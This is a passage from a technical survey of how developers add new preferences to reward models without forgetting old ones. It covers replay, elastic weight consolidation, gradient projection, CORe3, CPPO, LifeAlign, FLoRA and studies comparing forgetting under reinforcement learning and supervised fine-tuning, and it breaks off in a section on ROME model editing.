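A first check that takes little compute is to generate several answers to each prompt with the current policy and compare which answer scores highest under the old and new reward models. Reading the cases where the top answers differ may reveal a new preference for flattery or emojis before any training. A control model is essential here too, because equally accurate reward models often rank different answers highest.

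The final check is to train one policy with the old reward and another with the new one, starting from the same model and using the same prompts and settings. The developer then compares how often each policy shows the protected behaviors, with many samples per prompt because a policy's answers vary. If a language model grades the answers, its version has to stay fixed. Each comparison takes at least two training runs, and more to separate the new concept's effect from random variation, so it makes sense to save it for reward models that have passed the tests that take less compute.

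## Learning preferences and objectives one after another

A regression test shows which verdicts an update has broken, but only after the training is done. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, look for training methods that break less of what a model has already learned. Meta protects its chat characters' reward model by retraining it on all the data, old and new, but this works only for a developer who still has the old data. Privacy rules may have forced its deletion, or the developer may be adapting an open model that someone else trained.

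### Three defenses against forgetting

Replay needs only a sample of the old data. The training loss becomes

L_new(θ) + λ · L_old(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_old is the average loss on the stored old cases, and λ sets how much they count. Replay trains directly on old verdicts, so its main weakness is a gap in the sample. A thousand stored pairs with no refusals among them offer refusals little protection.

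Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in their paper on catastrophic forgetting, doesn't need old examples during the new training. Once the model has learned the old task, the developer estimates how much each parameter matters to it, and then penalizes movement of the important ones:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)².

The importance F_i is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on old data respond to a small change in parameter i. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, it is the average over old pairs of p(1 − p) · (∂gap/∂θ_i)², where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and p is the predicted probability that one of them wins.

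Suppose the new data pull two parameters from 0 toward 1, with a loss of ½(θ_i − 1)² for each, and the penalty strength λ is 1. Each parameter settles at 1/(1 + F_i), where F_i is its importance. A parameter with an importance of 9 moves 10% of the way, and one with an importance of 0.1 moves 91% of the way. The penalty treats every parameter separately, so it doesn't account for damage from changes that reinforce each other. It also relies on importance estimates made at the old parameter values, which become less accurate as the model moves away from those values.

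Gradient projection changes the direction of each training step. Let g_old be the direction in which an old pair's gap grows fastest, and g_new the same for a new pair. If their dot product is negative, the new lesson conflicts with the old one, and the developer removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / |g_old|²) · g_old.

For example, if a model has two parameters, with g_old = (1, 0) and g_new = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and |g_old|² is 1, so the update is (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). A step along (0, 1) leaves the old gap unchanged, whereas a step along g_new would have shrunk it. The new gap still widens, but half as fast as it would along g_new. Some methods for editing facts in a language model apply a related projection to changes in its weights.

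This protects the old verdict only to first order, because the gradient is the slope at the current parameters, and it changes as they move. Suppose the old gap is 0.5 + a − 2b², where the parameters a and b both start at zero. The gradient there is (1, 0), as in the example, so the projected update changes only b. One step of 0.1 reduces the old gap by only 0.02, but after five steps b is 0.5 and the gap is zero, and a sixth step reverses the verdict. Recalculating the projection at every step would prevent most of this loss, but the developer would need old examples throughout training, as with replay.

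Projection can also miss negative flips, because g_old is usually the average gradient of many old pairs. If one pair has the gradient (1, 1) and another has (1, −1), their average is (1, 0). Projection leaves the update (0, 1) unchanged because it is orthogonal to that average, but the update widens the first pair's reward gap and narrows the second's at the same rate. The average gap stays the same, while the model gets closer to reversing its preference on the second pair.

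### Old objectives without a reward signal

Sometimes a developer loses the old reward as well as the old data. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to stay in the middle of its lane. The sensors used to compute the reward for this fail, but some passengers still want the car to keep to the middle as it learns new things. The paper's method, CORe3, is the closest match in this literature to adding an objective to an existing reward.

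The agent in their set-up maximizes a weighted sum of several rewards, and the user supplies the weights. In each new task, the environment gives true rewards only for the current objectives. CORe3 supplies the missing ones with a learned reward model, which has a shared encoder and a separate head for each objective:

1. While an objective's true reward is available, its head learns to predict it.
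2. When a new task begins, CORe3 adds heads for any new objectives and deletes the experience it had stored from the previous task.
3. As the agent gathers new experience, the old heads estimate what each action would have earned under the old objectives.
4. The agent trains on the true rewards for current objectives and the estimated rewards for old ones.

CORe3 scores every new action on every objective, so the agent can learn to trade the objectives off. Ordinary replay would store old actions with old rewards and leave new actions with new rewards, so the agent would seldom learn how a single action scores on both old and new objectives.

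Errors in the recreated rewards affect the agent's behavior. Li and colleagues prove that if no estimate is off by more than δ, the resulting policy earns at most 2δ/(1 − γ) less than the best possible policy, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and at most 1 point per step, the highest possible total is 100 points, and errors of up to 0.01 per step lower the total by at most 2 points. But this guarantee holds only if errors are small in every state, including states that the agent reaches only after learning something new, where an old head has had no training.

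Li and colleagues tested CORe3 in four simulations, each with five tasks in sequence and two objectives per task. In Fruit Tree, the agent picks a path through a tree to fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. Grid has five goal positions. The Ant robot's objectives are to save energy and move in four directions, and the one-legged Hopper's are to save energy, move forward or backward, jump high and stay low.

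The table gives each method's hypervolume relative to that of the same agent without recreated rewards. Hypervolume measures how good a range of trade-offs the agent can achieve across all the objectives. The figure in parentheses is the average relative change on earlier tasks after later training, so a negative number means forgetting.

| Method | Fruit Tree | Grid | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
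| No recreated rewards | 1.00 (−0.12) | 1.00 (−0.44) | 1.00 (−0.27) | 1.00 (−0.40) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.04 (−0.14) | 2.26 (−0.58) | 1.03 (−0.35) | 1.01 (−0.37) |
| Replay of stored experience | 0.85 (0.00) | 4.21 (−0.14) | 1.78 (0.01) | 2.03 (−0.38) |
| CORe3 | 1.06 (0.02) | 4.54 (−0.17) | 1.89 (0.11) | 8.23 (0.06) |
| True rewards for all objectives | 1.10 (0.03) | 4.60 (−0.07) | 2.30 (0.34) | 7.84 (0.11) |

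The first row is the main ablation because it removes only the recreated rewards. In one Ant task, the agent without them lost about half its performance on an objective whose reward had disappeared, while the agent with them kept improving. Elastic weight consolidation did little to stop the forgetting.

Li and colleagues report that CORe3 outperformed the best competing method, replay, by 171%. That figure is the difference between the two methods' average gains over the first row, 293% for CORe3 and 122% for replay. Most of the difference comes from Hopper, without which the average gains are 150% and 128%. CORe3 did better than replay in every simulation, but usually by a modest amount.

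All these results measure the policy, but they also give indirect evidence about the reward model, because the last row shows what the agent could do with perfect rewards. CORe3 came close to that in three simulations and fell clearly short in Ant. In Hopper, it did best with an ensemble of five reward models, about as well with ten, and worse with fewer than five, so the quality of the estimates mattered.

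The old heads may have stayed accurate because later training barely changed them. According to the paper's text, after the first task CORe3 updates only the heads for current objectives. But the pseudocode also lists the shared encoder among the updated parameters, and changing the encoder could make the old heads' estimates drift. A chatbot's reward model normally has one head for all concepts, so it has no separate heads for earlier concepts that training could leave unchanged. Its preference pairs also rarely show which concept decided the label, whereas CORe3 learns from a separate numerical reward for each objective.

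### Chatbots that learn one set of preferences after another

Research on language models has mostly measured what the policy forgets, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) also tested the reward model in *CPPO*. They divided a collection of human judgments about summaries of Reddit posts into two tasks, one covering posts about relationships and the other covering 28 other subjects, such as books, travel and cooking. The table shows how often the reward model ranked two summaries in the same order as people did.

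| Reward model | Relationship posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 74.4% | – |
| After the second task, no protection | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After the second task, with an importance penalty | 72.0% | 74.8% |

The importance penalty, memory aware synapses, is related to elastic weight consolidation and measures how sensitive the model's output is to each parameter. It cut the loss on relationship posts from 4.7 points to 2.4 and barely reduced performance on the new task. The test set had about 45,000 relationship pairs, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain a loss of this size, although another training run might give a somewhat different figure.

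Without protection, the update must have caused negative flips on at least 4.7% of all the relationship pairs, or 6.3% of those the old model had ranked correctly. The true rates are higher if the update also fixed some old mistakes. The change was mild, because the goal of both tasks is a good summary. Meta's reward model, which kept training on its old data, never lost more than two points on an old batch from one version to the next.

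CPPO itself is a method for protecting the policy. It modifies PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, by giving each summary that the policy generates two weights:

α · (PPO objective) − β · (log π_new − log π_old)².

The weight α controls how strongly the policy learns from a summary, and β controls how strongly it keeps the summary's probability under the old policy. Both weights are high when the old policy was likely to write the summary and the summary scores well. If the summary was likely but scores badly, β is low so that the policy can unlearn it.

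The scores come from the current reward model, which Zhang and colleagues assume rates the old kind of output about as its predecessor did. Their accuracy figures show that this is only roughly true. If the reward model has forgotten a preference, the matching behavior no longer scores well, and CPPO may let the policy drop it.

COPR, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, keeps the policy close to the best policies for earlier preferences. It used three datasets, whereas the earlier work used two halves of one. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that two or three tasks are still too few to show how a model handles a long series of changing preferences. They built a sequence of six datasets, which cover, in order, instruction following, question answering, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

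They trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot directly on the preference pairs, using a form of direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Another language model then graded the chatbot's replies. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Average change on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −11.8 | 46.2 |
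| Gradient projection with stored examples | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| CPPO | −10.2 | 46.1 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| Learned prompts (L2P) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Training on all six datasets at once | – | 57.0 |

The middle column is misleading by itself. Elastic weight consolidation, gradient projection and CPPO all show more forgetting than training without protection because they had learned each task better and had more to lose, and they still finished with higher scores. L2P had the best figure for forgetting but the worst final score. A report of low forgetting should therefore also include a measure of how much the model learned.

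LifeAlign combines replay with two other methods. It changes the loss on each preference pair to

−(1 − p)² · log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct preference. The factor (1 − p)² is 0.25 when the model is undecided and only 0.01 when it is 90% sure, so pairs that it has already learned hardly affect the weights. After each task, LifeAlign also takes the whole change in the weights, discards its weakest components as noise, and halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier tasks' changes. Removing that part entirely worked less well than halving it, which suggests that some of the overlap with earlier learning was helpful.

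Most of LifeAlign's improvement came from the step that handles weight changes. Without that step or the new loss, the final score was 49.1, the same as for replay. The new loss alone raised it to 51.8, the weight step alone to 55.6, and both together to 57.4. But the benefit depended on the model. With Llama 3.1, LifeAlign scored 60.8 and replay 57.3. With Mistral, the scores were 60.1 and 59.4, and LifeAlign lost 1.7 points on earlier tasks. Plain replay is a strong baseline for a developer who can keep some old data.

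*LifeAlign* reports only the quality of the chatbot's replies. A policy trained this way also implies a reward, but the researchers didn't use it to rank the old preference pairs again, so their results don't show how many old preferences reversed.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

A policy may need none of these defenses if reinforcement learning forgets little to begin with. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the best case for this in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across dozens of training settings and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of the old performance, while supervised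 fine-tuning lost much more, especially in mathematics.

Like *Retaining by Doing*, they attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the policy's own outputs. Many policies can solve a new task, and they argue that this training tends to find one near the old policy. They tested this on the science questions with four training methods. The two that learned from the model's own outputs forgot less than the two that used outside data, whether or not the method also trained on wrong answers. In a separate small experiment, supervised training on outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself, so the data seem to matter more than the algorithm.

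Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, used a longer sequence of seven sets of questions about images. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best level under supervised training and 2.3 points under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. But the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may have increased forgetting. GRPO learned some tasks less well. On questions about medical images, it finished at 41.3%, against 62.2% for supervised training. Its average across all seven tasks was still higher, at 60.0% against 54.0%.

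*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* challenges these results with a harder sequence of tasks. It argues that the datasets in the seven-task study were two to seven years older than the model, which may have already been trained on similar material and so retained it easily. The paper instead uses five datasets released in 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table compares the two sequences. For the newer one, the loss is the average accuracy just after each task is learned minus the average accuracy after the final task.

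| Sequence and model size | Points lost, supervised | Points lost, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Seven older datasets, 7 billion parameters | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Five newer datasets, 2 billion | 22.2 | 11.6 |
| Five newer datasets, 4 billion | 22.5 | 10.9 |
| Five newer datasets, 8 billion | 20.0 | 9.5 |

Reinforcement learning still lost only about half as much as supervised training, which is consistent with the claim that it forgets less, but it forgot too much to make other protection unnecessary. In the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised navigation accuracy from 20.8% to 46.1%, and training on the next task, mathematics, cut it to 11.0%. Navigation accounted for more than half of the points this model lost, so how much a model forgets depends heavily on which tasks follow each other.

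The two studies' results also differ on general abilities. In the seven-task study, GRPO slightly improved the model's score on MMMU, a broad test of questions about images, from 52.1% to 54.2%. In *RL Forgets!*, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after supervised training. Neither study fully isolates the effect of the training method. In *RL Forgets!*, for example, the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned step by step before answering, while the supervised ones answered directly.

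### Why distance on new prompts can miss forgetting

A developer without old data would like to predict forgetting from the new task alone. Shenfeld and colleagues propose the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are. For one prompt x, it is

KL(old, new) = Σ π_old(y | x) · log(π_old(y | x) / π_new(y | x)),

summed over all possible answers y. Averaged over the new task's prompts, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. Movement of the weights, scaled by their Fisher importance as in elastic weight consolidation, explained only 58% in the classifier.

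But a policy that stays close on new prompts may not stay close on old ones. Suppose a policy has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. It answers a new kind of prompt correctly with probability sigmoid(a + b), initially 50%, and an old kind with probability sigmoid(2.2 − a), initially 90%. Training has to raise the probability for the new kind to 90%, which it can do by increasing either parameter to 2.2.

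| Parameter changed | New prompts, correct | KL on new prompts | Old prompts, correct | KL on old prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 90% | 0.51 | 90% | 0 |
| a | 90% | 0.51 | 50% | 0.37 |

The two updates look identical on new prompts, but one lowers the score on old prompts by 40 points, a drop that only the last column shows.

*RL Forgets!* proves that distance on old prompts does limit forgetting. If old rewards vary by at most B and answers have H tokens, the words or word pieces that a model generates one at a time, the average old reward changes by at most

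B · √(H · D / 2),

where D is the average KL per token, measured on old prompts and on text that the old policy would write. In the example, B and H are both 1 and D is 0.37, so the limit is 43 points, close to the actual loss of 40. For long answers the limit is much looser. With 1,000 tokens and a D of just 0.001 it already allows a loss of 71 points, so it explains what to measure better than it predicts the damage.

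These results are compatible with the pattern in *RL's Razor*, which compared many training runs on the same new task, starting from the same model. Under those conditions, a run that moves the model further on new prompts probably also moves it further on old ones. That relationship can change when the new task changes. A developer could use distance on new prompts to choose between training settings for one update, but the same distance may not be equally safe for the next.

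The usual drift penalty also uses new prompts, which is why *RL Forgets!* concludes that it doesn't help, but the detailed results are more mixed. In the 4-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty to GRPO cut the average loss from 10.9 to 6.5 points and raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss fell by a similar amount, but only because the model had learned less, and final accuracy dropped from 44.3% to 42.3%. Lai and colleagues found that removing the penalty barely changed the final average but made training unstable on the later tasks.

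If a developer has kept some old prompts, they can apply the penalty to those instead, even without the old labels. The drift penalty that confined the goblin habit to one persona worked this way.

*RL Forgets!* proposes continual policy optimization, a method that needs no old prompts. It finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, uses that movement as an easily computed substitute for Fisher importance, and penalizes further changes to those weights. The average loss was 2.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.8 in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 14 for GSPO, the unprotected method that learned new tasks best. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped. The smallest model still lost 11.5 points, so the method may need spare capacity to work well.

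Drift on old cases is easier to measure in a reward model than in a policy because the developer doesn't have to generate any text. But the main advantage of reinforcement learning is the freedom to choose a nearby solution among many good answers. A reward model can't benefit much from this, because a preference pair has only one correct ranking.

The reward model has some freedom in how wide to make the gap between two answers' scores. Standard training keeps pushing the preferred answer's probability toward 100%, although 70% already ranks the pair correctly. A lower target for new pairs might therefore teach the new concept while changing the scores of old pairs less. None of these studies tried this, and it could slow later policy training, since Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns slowly from a reward model with small gaps.

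## Robots taught a new preference: when the reward model forgets the task

A chatbot's reward model usually represents all its concepts with the same parameters, but a robot's reward can be a short list of features, each with its own weight. A feature is a number that describes the robot's situation, such as its arm's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. A developer can add a concept to this kind of reward by adding a feature to the list.

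### Teaching a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let a person add the feature while the robot is working. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes it aside. The method then works as follows:

1. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push, and asks for help if they explain it poorly.
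2. The person gives a few "feature traces" by moving the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to places where it is absent.
3. A small neural network learns the feature from the order of the positions. Each position in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. The starts of all traces should also score about the same, and so should the ends.
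4. The feature joins the list with a weight of zero, and the robot uses the original push to adjust the weights.
5. The robot plans a new path.

The fourth step determines what happens to the earlier preferences. If every feature is a penalty, the general rule is

new weights = old weights − α · (feature totals on the corrected path − feature totals on the original path),

where α is the step size. Suppose the old weight on height is 10, and the push lowers the laptop total by 4 but also raises the height total by 2. With α = 1, the laptop weight rises from 0 to 4 and the height weight falls from 10 to 8. The robot will now worry less about height everywhere, including at tables without a laptop, although its owner never expressed an opinion about height.

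Bobu and colleagues avoid this by adjusting only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after a lesson is the new one. This keeps the trade-offs among the old features the same. The new feature can still override them, as it should near a laptop, but an inaccurate feature could also do so elsewhere. Accurate features were hard to learn because the positions and orientations of the arm's joints are closely correlated, and the network picked up accidental patterns. The researchers had to train each feature on only positions or only orientations. An automatic method for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time.

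The method was tested on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing from the reward model. It learned the missing feature from traces, while the comparison method learned the missing part of the reward from full demonstrations of the task. When given as many traces as the comparison method had demonstrations, up to 10, the new method produced a reward closer to the true one across 10,000 test positions. Its reward was also closer when 12 people who were new to the method taught the features in a simulator. These tests measure the whole reward, including the old features, but they don't compare the trade-offs between old features before and after the new one is added.

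*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in which a person first teaches every feature and the robot then estimates all the weights together from demonstrations. This worked well when experts taught the features, but noisy features from novices gave no reliable advantage over learning from demonstrations alone. A developer who reran this procedure to add a feature would also re-estimate every old weight. If the new demonstrations never brought the arm near a person, they would provide little evidence of how strongly it should avoid people.

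### When features accumulate

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested a series of additions to a reward model. A simulated arm carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball through five stages with different objects on the table. At each stage it received a correction in words, such as to keep away from the laptop. A language model turned the correction into a feature, and the robot learned its weights from demonstrations. The researchers then measured how well the features learned up to each stage worked in all five stages.

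A method that could only add features did worse as corrections accumulated, although it never altered an old feature. The paper attributes this to irrelevant features, features that were too narrow (avoiding laptops when the user meant all electronics), and overfitting to the latest stage. The paper's own method, FLEX, can add, broaden, or delete features, and its performance stayed high throughout. The researchers designed the sequence to require all three operations, which favored FLEX. Deletion can also remove a preference that the user still has. In a separate test on simpler problems, the deletion step made the wrong choice in 4 of 105 trials.

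### The robot that forgot its drawer

Many robot reward models are single neural networks with no separate weight for each concept. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of teaching such a network a new preference from very little data. They started with a simulated arm whose reward model had learned from 5,000 preference pairs to favor closing a drawer. They then added 200 pairs that favored closing it from the right.

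After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole reward model, only a narrow region of the sampled situations received high scores. A policy trained with this reward learned to avoid the left side but failed to close the drawer. It might, for example, push the table from the right instead. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting, in which the reward model overfits the new preferences and no longer scores the original task properly. Overfitting is easy here because the network has more than 130,000 weights and the 200 pairs cover only a small part of what the arm can do.

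A program supplied the labels, about 10% of which were wrong. It compared clips by the sum of the original task's reward and the reward for the new style, so the new pairs still carried some information about closing drawers. A person asked only which side looked better would provide less of that information, and forgetting could be worse.

### Low-rank adaptation

FLoRA applies low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune language models cheaply, to the reward model. For each hidden layer, it freezes the original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, A and B. The layer's output for an input x becomes

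Wx + (α/r) · BAx.

The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α scales the addition. Marta and colleagues used 16 for both, so the factor α/r was 1. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights in W. At rank 16, A and B have 4,096 each, so training adjusts 8,192 values. B starts at zero, so the reward model's scores are initially unchanged.

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with full fine-tuning, SURF, and co-training. SURF creates extra training pairs by shortening clips and by using the reward model's high-confidence predictions as labels. Co-training is replay with the original preference pairs.

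In each case, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch with the adapted reward. Because the policy had no earlier training, its performance on the original task is good evidence of what the reward model had retained. The tests used three robot arm tasks, with a new preference for staying off the left side, and three walking or running robots, with a new preference for holding the body or head higher.

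The first table gives the average return, or total reward, on the original task, where higher is better. The ± figures show the variation across five training runs.

| Task and number of new pairs | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | 3,576 ± 927 | 3,506 ± 581 | 2,432 ± 1,012 | 2,971 ± 854 |
| Close drawer, 400 | 4,622 ± 59 | 4,203 ± 403 | 3,663 ± 361 | 3,412 ± 991 |
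| Press button, 200 | 1,044 ± 449 | 738 ± 477 | 1,035 ± 339 | 210 ± 45 |
| Press button, 400 | 1,825 ± 661 | 1,941 ± 631 | 1,638 ± 304 | 1,290 ± 512 |
| Press button behind wall, 200 | 1,134 ± 449 | 1,258 ± 80 | 952 ± 234 | 393 ± 78 |
| Press button behind wall, 400 | 1,645 ± 628 | 1,585 ± 365 | 1,392 ± 403 | 727 ± 219 |
| Walker, 50 | 482 ± 243 | 577 ± 105 | 561 ± 91 | 328 ± 144 |
| Walker, 100 | 686 ± 75 | 632 ± 38 | 622 ± 96 | 333 ± 138 |
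| Cheetah, 20 | 429 ± 98 | 226 ± 65 | 294 ± 111 | 210 ± 50 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 450 ± 52 | 450 ± 60 | 386 ± 40 | 319 ± 107 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 166 ± 37 | 146 ± 55 | 123 ± 26 | 99 ± 57 |
| Quadruped, 100 | 191 ± 55 | 187 ± 46 | 131 ± 33 | 118 ± 41 |

The second table gives the average return for the new style. Higher is again better, so −18 beats −94.

| Task and number of new pairs | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
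|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | −94 | −126 | −29 | −18 |
| Close drawer, 400 | −3.9 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −10.7 |
| Press button, 200 | −13 | −21 | −4.9 | −22 |
| Press button, 400 | −4.4 | −13.4 | −11.9 | −7.4 |
| Press button behind wall, 200 | −14 | −16 | −6.6 | −18 |
| Press button behind wall, 400 | −13.4 | −8.7 | −6.1 | −4.9 |
| Walker, 50 | 633 | 775 | 826 | 722 |
| Walker, 100 | 917 | 856 | 916 | 864 |
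| Cheetah, 20 | −92 | −49 | −116 | −56 |
| Cheetah, 50 | −41 | −38 | −25 | −45 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 861 | 863 | 860 | 806 |
| Quadruped, 100 | 870 | 873 | 867 | 844 |

### Where the benefit is clear

FLoRA kept more of the original task than full fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons. In six of them, the ± ranges don't overlap: the drawer with 400 pairs, the button with 200, the button behind a wall with either number of pairs, Walker with 100 and Cheetah with 20.

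The six don't include the drawer task with 200 pairs, which is the example that introduces the problem. In that case, FLoRA had a higher average than full fine-tuning, but both varied widely between runs, and full fine-tuning learned the new style much better. With 400 pairs, FLoRA did better on both measures.

FLoRA's advantage over SURF is much weaker. SURF did better on the original task in three comparisons and tied in one, and the ranges overlap in every comparison except Cheetah with 20 pairs. SURF also learned the style better in that case. FLoRA had the best style score in only two of the 12 comparisons. Marta and colleagues also tested the two methods together, and the combination beat each method alone on the original task in every comparison.

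Co-training kept less of the original task than FLoRA in all but one comparison, which is surprising because it still had the old data. The ranges usually overlap, though. This is weak evidence against replay in general, because the result may depend on how the old and new pairs were balanced, and replay was a strong baseline in the studies of chatbots.

Neither table includes the robot's performance before the update, so the tables show which methods kept more of the original task but not how much each one lost.

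Marta and colleagues also compared the reward models directly with the original reward for the drawer task, using the EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. This distance ignores the harmless kinds of reward change described in the first section and runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. It was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.257 for SURF, 0.311 for co-training and 0.327 for full fine-tuning. This fits the claim that FLoRA forgets less. But the distance also includes the change that the developer wanted, so a reward model that had learned nothing would have a distance of 0. With 200 pairs, FLoRA had learned the style less well than full fine-tuning, which may explain part of its smaller distance.

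### Tests on real robots

Marta and colleagues also transferred policies trained in simulation to two real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot that could already follow a person, learned from 100 new preference pairs to stay on one particular side of the person. A Franka arm learned from 200 pairs to close a drawer slowly.

| Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot: reached its goal | 65% | 75% | 10% |
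| Spot: near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Spot: average distance from goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |
| Franka: distance the drawer moved | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Franka: average speed | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

In 20 trials per method, Spot reached its goal 13 times under FLoRA and twice after full fine-tuning. A trial counted as a success if Spot came within half a meter of the goal. Spot's average distance from the goal was almost the same under both methods, so the fine-tuned robot may often have stopped just outside that limit, and the success counts may overstate how much of the original skill it lost. Under SURF, Spot reached the goal slightly more often than under FLoRA, but it came close to hitting the person in 8 trials, compared with 2 under FLoRA.

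On the Franka arm, the fine-tuned policy barely moved the drawer. FLoRA moved it furthest and most slowly, but no method closed it. Marta and colleagues attribute this failure to differences between the real and simulated drawer springs. They ran only six trials per method, and repeated trials of one trained policy don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

### What frozen weights do and don't protect

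Because W is frozen, a developer can recover the old reward model exactly by removing BA. After ordinary fine-tuning, they would need a saved copy. But while BA is in place, it acts on every input, including those unrelated to the new preference. Its low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer's output can change, but not the size of the change.

As an invented example, suppose the old reward gives 2 points for a closed drawer and 0 for an open one. The update keeps this rule and adds a term that gives d points when the arm is on the right and −d when it is on the left.

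| Situation | Old score | Score with d = 0.5 | Score with d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, arm on the right | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Closed, arm on the left | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Open, arm on the right | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Open, arm on the left | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With d = 0.5, the robot prefers the right side but still prefers any closed drawer to any open one. With d = 1.5, it would rather leave the drawer open and wait on the right than close it from the left, so if something blocks the way to the drawer from the right, the robot will stop closing it. New preference pairs that compare only right with left, with the drawer equally closed in both, don't prevent this, because the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs keeps falling as d grows.

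The paper's experiments on Cheetah suggest that the size of the addition matters more than its rank. Changing the rank from 2 to 32 made little difference, but increasing the weight α improved the new style and reduced performance on the original task. α is therefore a useful control, but developers need to test the original task to know where to set it.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example of a frozen reward losing its influence. They kept a robot's initial reward fixed and trained a second network to add to it. When they reversed the initial reward so that it favored the wrong behavior, the robot still reached a 100% success rate because the added network learned to cancel it. They wanted this result, but an added network trained on bad or narrow preferences could cancel a good reward in the same way.

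Work by Cao and colleagues suggests another reason why fine-tuning a reward model can fail. On a button-pressing task, a reward learned from demonstrations and then fine-tuned on preferences reached only 20% success, while the same reward with a separate learned addition reached 100%. They attribute the failure largely to the abrupt change in training signal, which made learning unstable. A robot that performs badly after an update therefore hasn't necessarily forgotten an old preference. Checking the reward model on old preference pairs would help distinguish forgetting from unstable learning.

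Low-rank adaptation also reduces forgetting in language models, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT model learned several text tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with low-rank adaptation. But final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with low-rank adaptation, so the model had also learned less with low-rank adaptation.

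*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary low-rank adaptation still caused a substantial drop in earlier abilities. It proposes a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation. The version of this method that best preserved old knowledge scored 65.9% on the earlier material, compared with 60.9% for the baseline. A developer could add a similar penalty to FLoRA, or apply a correction only in the situations that the new preference concerns.

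## Editing facts in language models: what each edit does to the rest

Low-rank adaptation limits the form of an update but still learns it by ordinary training. In model editing, a developer instead calculates a change to one or a few weight matrices that is meant to alter a single fact, such as who owns Twitter, and nothing else. Researchers have made thousands of these edits and checked whether other facts stayed the same. Their experiments used language models that generate text, not reward models, but they provide the most detailed measurements of how a small, targeted change affects the rest of a network.

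### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, and editors usually change the second of its two weight matrices, W. They treat W as a lookup table that takes a key k and returns a value v = Wk. The key is a vector that encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the capital of France", and the value is a vector that encodes the answer. To change a fact, the editor finds a value v* that leads the model to the new answer, then changes W so that it maps the fact's key k* to v*.

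ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from 2022, adds one matrix to W. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) give it as

Δ = (v* − Wk*) · k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C summarizes which directions ordinary keys use. Multiplying Δ by k* cancels the fraction, so (W + Δ)k* equals v* exactly. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by

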